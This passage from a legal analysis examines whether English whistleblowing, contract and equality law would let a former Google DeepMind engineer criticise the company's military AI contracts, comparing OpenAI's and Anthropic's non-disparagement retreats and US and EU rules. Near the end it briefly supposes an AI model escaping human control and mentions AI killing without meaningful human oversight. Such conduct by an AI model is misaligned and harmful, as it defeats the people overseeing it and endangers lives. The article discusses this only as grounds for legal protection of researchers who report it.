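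It is unclear whether a purely American offence would trigger the exclusion. Section 43B expressly counts wrongdoing under foreign law, but its sentence on offences committed by the whistleblower does not mention foreign law. The leak might not qualify anyway, because a term allowing "any lawful government purpose" doesn't show that anyone has broken the law, though it may alarm people. Even a leak that qualified would be protected only against the employer, since employment law provides no defence to a criminal charge. An engineer in this position would be much safer asking a lawyer first, because section 43D protects a qualifying disclosure made while getting legal advice.

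### Can someone object to a lawful contract?

Whistleblowing law would not protect Liguori if she had said only that Google should never supply an army, however carefully the army behaves, because that is a moral judgement and contains no information about crime, danger or concealment. The law is designed to uncover failures to meet existing standards, but much of her case is that those standards are wrong.

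Discrimination law may give moral objectors a little more protection. The Equality Act 2010 protects serious philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), the Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that a belief about climate change and the moral duties that follow from it could qualify. In *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that an employer who dismisses someone for objectionably expressing a protected belief must show that dismissal was proportionate. A sincere and developed opposition to military AI might therefore help an employee whom Google sacked for speaking. But no court is known to have held that such a belief defeats a non-disparagement clause binding everyone equally.

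### What could Google ask a court for?

Google could sue for breach of contract over a statement that is not a protected disclosure. This would be more attractive than suing for defamation, where truth and honest opinion are defences and a company must show serious financial loss. If the clause bans even true criticism, Google could avoid those defences, though it would still have to prove a loss to recover more than token damages.

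Google would find it hard to prove how much Liguori's criticism cost it. If a bank cancelled a £5 million cloud contract a week after the Ette Media interview, Google would have to show that the bank left because of Liguori, not because of the price or five years of press coverage of Project Nimbus. It would also have to subtract from its claim the costs it saved by not supplying the bank.

An injunction, a court order to stop speaking, is the more serious threat because someone who disobeys one can go to prison. But section 12 of the Human Rights Act 1998 makes it difficult to get one before trial. The company must normally show that it is likely to win at trial. The court must also have particular regard to freedom of expression and, for journalistic material, consider how far the information is already public. Most of what Liguori has said about the contracts is already public.

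Google could in theory claim the profits if Liguori wrote a book. In *Attorney General v Blake* (2000), the House of Lords ordered that the government receive the royalties still due to George Blake, a former British spy who had betrayed secrets to the Soviet Union. His book broke a lifelong confidentiality undertaking, although its contents were no longer secret. But the judges treated this remedy as exceptional, and Liguori, a research engineer who worked on electricity grids, is in a very different position from Blake.

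Most former employees probably worry more about the cost of defending the case than about losing it. The loser normally pays much of the winner's costs, but only at the end, and a new parent without a job might not be able to keep paying lawyers until then.

### Would a court enforce a ban for life?

English judges generally hold people to their contracts, including contracts to stay silent. In *Attorney General v Barker* (1990), the Court of Appeal upheld an undertaking with no time limit by a former employee of the royal household. In *ABC v Telegraph Media Group* (2018), the court temporarily stopped a newspaper from publishing allegations of misconduct by a businessman, later named as Philip Green. Some of the information came from people who had signed non-disclosure agreements when they settled their complaints. The court gave weight to those agreements, partly because the people who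 signed them had received independent legal advice.

Google could cite both cases, but they concerned confidential information. Google's clause also covers opinions and facts that anyone can read in a newspaper. Staff signed it when they were hired, not as part of a settlement that paid them to stay silent. There is no sign that they had independent legal advice, and some had apparently forgotten about the clause.

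A former employee could also invoke restraint of trade, the doctrine that courts use to strike down excessive non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a rival after they leave. Under the doctrine, such a restriction must protect a legitimate interest and go no further than is reasonable. A Google spokesperson used the same language in TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*, saying that the company uses non-competes selectively "to protect our legitimate interests". English courts seldom enforce a non-compete for much more than a year, and they would not enforce a lifelong one.

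It is less clear that the doctrine applies to criticism, because an engineer can find another job without criticising the last employer. A former employee who became a journalist, an academic or a campaigner would have a better argument, since criticising AI companies might be part of the new job. If the doctrine did apply, a court might be able to delete the words that extend the ban beyond employment and keep the rest, much as Google has already done in its new contracts.

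A court would probably enforce a ban on public criticism by a current Google employee, except for protected disclosures. It would probably refuse to stop a former employee from making true statements on a matter of public interest. The outcome is hardest to predict for someone who makes abusive or careless remarks soon after leaving.

Companies sometimes use such clauses against former employees. In March 2025, within days of the publication of Wynn-Williams's memoir, an American arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it and to stop making disparaging remarks about Meta, Facebook's parent company. The order relied on an agreement she had signed when she left in 2017. Her case is of limited use as a precedent in Britain because it involved an exit agreement and private arbitration in the United States.

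### How much protection does a spoken promise give?

Google's promise not to enforce the clause against former employees has some legal value. Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court may hold a company to a clear promise not to use a contractual right if someone has relied on the promise and breaking it would be unfair. The promise need not be in writing.

A promise must be clear, and reports of what Google said range from "will not enforce", which would be a good basis for a defence, to "does not plan to", which is closer to a forecast. A former employee would also have to show that a promise made to current staff was meant for people like her.

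If Liguori criticised Google on 21 October, before the promise, and again on 20 November, after it, she could claim to have relied on the promise only for the November remarks. A company normally has six years to sue for breach of contract in England, so the October remarks could in theory remain a risk until October 2032. Google would look ridiculous if it sued over them after what it has said, and that would probably protect her better than the doctrine.

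The doctrine also tends to suspend rights rather than end them. In *Central London Property Trust v High Trees House* (1947), a landlord who had accepted half rent during the war could charge full rent again once the conditions that led to the reduction had ended. By the same reasoning, Google might be able to give reasonable notice, perhaps years from now under a new chief executive, that it would enforce the clause in future. A signed deed releasing each person from the clause would remove nearly all of this doubt, at little cost to Google.

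### What OpenAI gave up

In 2024, OpenAI's exit agreement imposed a lifetime ban on criticizing the company and forbade departing employees even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned. Kelsey Piper, in the passage reproduced by Willison, wrote that this equity was "likely worth millions of dollars".

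OpenAI gave in within about a week of her first report in May 2024. Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to equity, and that the company had never taken back anyone's equity. OpenAI removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit paperwork and told former employees it was releasing them from it, unless the obligation was mutual.

Google's clause seems to carry no financial threat like OpenAI's, so staff who break it risk less immediately. But OpenAI's staff learned what they were giving up when they left, and could refuse to sign if they were willing to lose the money, whereas Google's staff had agreed before they knew what they might want to criticise. OpenAI also did more to release people by contacting those already bound, while Google has so far relied mainly on an announcement.

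Anthropic also had to retreat, acknowledging in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. It said anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to disclose it, and that it would not enforce the terms against people raising safety concerns. That October, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous AI, Anthropic promised not to impose non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

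That is a better promise than Google's because it is written and public, but it might not cover Liguori. Saying that Claude reliably helps an army she opposes may not count as raising a safety concern, whereas saying that it might help a terrorist plainly would. Other companies' policies are harder to compare. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that, of seven leading AI companies, only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full.

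### Would American or European law protect her?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars large AI developers from using contracts to stop some employees reporting catastrophic risks. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but the law does not cover disclosures to the press. Liguori, who worked on electricity grids in London, would not qualify.

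SB 53 would not cover the subject of her criticism either. It limits "catastrophic risk" to a few kinds of incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also expressly excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so it does not cover a complaint that the Pentagon agreement permits something lawful but wrong. That exclusion does not apply to a complaint about Israel, but the complaint would still have to involve one of the listed incidents, such as a killing that the AI carried out without meaningful human oversight.

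An older federal law on defence contractors is more useful. It protects their employees when they report illegality, abuse of authority or a substantial danger to public health or safety connected with a Pentagon contract, and employers cannot make them waive that protection. It covers reports to Congress and the Pentagon's inspector general, among others, but not to newspapers. An American engineer who found the Pentagon using Gemini illegally and reported it through one of these channels would have a good claim to protection, but one who only objected to its use for "any lawful government purpose" would not. It is doubtful whether the law protects staff employed in Britain.

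The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 but Congress apparently has not passed, would cover more of the industry. It would protect current and former AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, and employers could not use contracts to waive that protection. A report of unreliable targeting software might well qualify, but the bill covers reports made to officials, Congress or managers, and not criticism made on a podcast.

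The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 gives workers more freedom to go public. They may do so if they report through official channels and get no adequate response in time, or immediately if there is a clear and urgent danger to the public. Employers cannot use contracts to remove these rights. But the directive covers only breaches of EU law in listed areas, and it leaves most defence and national security matters to national governments. The EU's AI Act also protects whistleblowers, but it does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes. Britain has left the EU, so neither law protects Google DeepMind's London staff.

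British law is therefore better for Liguori than it first appears. It covers the whole workforce, applies to wrongdoing abroad, has no general exception for military contracts and sometimes protects disclosures to the press. She would still have to show more than a moral objection, as she would under all the other laws.

### The case for a ban, and who it keeps quiet

An employer has some good reasons to want such a clause. People tend to believe insiders, even those with no special knowledge of the matter. Liguori, for example, did not see the military contracts in her job. A company may be unable to answer a critic fully without revealing a customer's secrets. Colleagues may speak less freely in meetings if they expect one of them to describe the discussion on a podcast.

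These reasons support a duty of confidentiality and perhaps a ban on public attacks by current staff, but they do little to support a lifelong ban on true criticism. A confidentiality duty already covers private meetings, and a company can sue a former employee for defamation over a damaging falsehood. The lifelong ban adds the power to punish statements that are neither secret nor false. It is hard to see why Google would need that power over someone who left 30 years ago.

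Wynn-Williams made the public's case in her lecture. According to Bot Mutiny, she argued that lawmakers, journalists and the legal system can only look in from outside, while "The people who know are on the inside." This is a strong argument about things that only staff can see, such as the results of a safety test or a manager's decision to ignore them. It applies less directly to Liguori's claims about Project Nimbus, because outsiders had already established most of them, though largely from documents that somebody had been willing to leak.

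Removing the gag clause would free people to give opinions, discuss public facts and explain why they left, but it would not make those leaks lawful, because the duty of confidentiality would remain. For the public to learn more of what only insiders know, Parliament would have to widen the list in section 43B, as it did for sexual harassment. It could add serious risks from AI, which would help a researcher who finds that a model is escaping human control. If the new category covered only AI that fails or misbehaves, it would leave out Liguori's main complaint, which is about AI that works as intended for a customer acting within the law.
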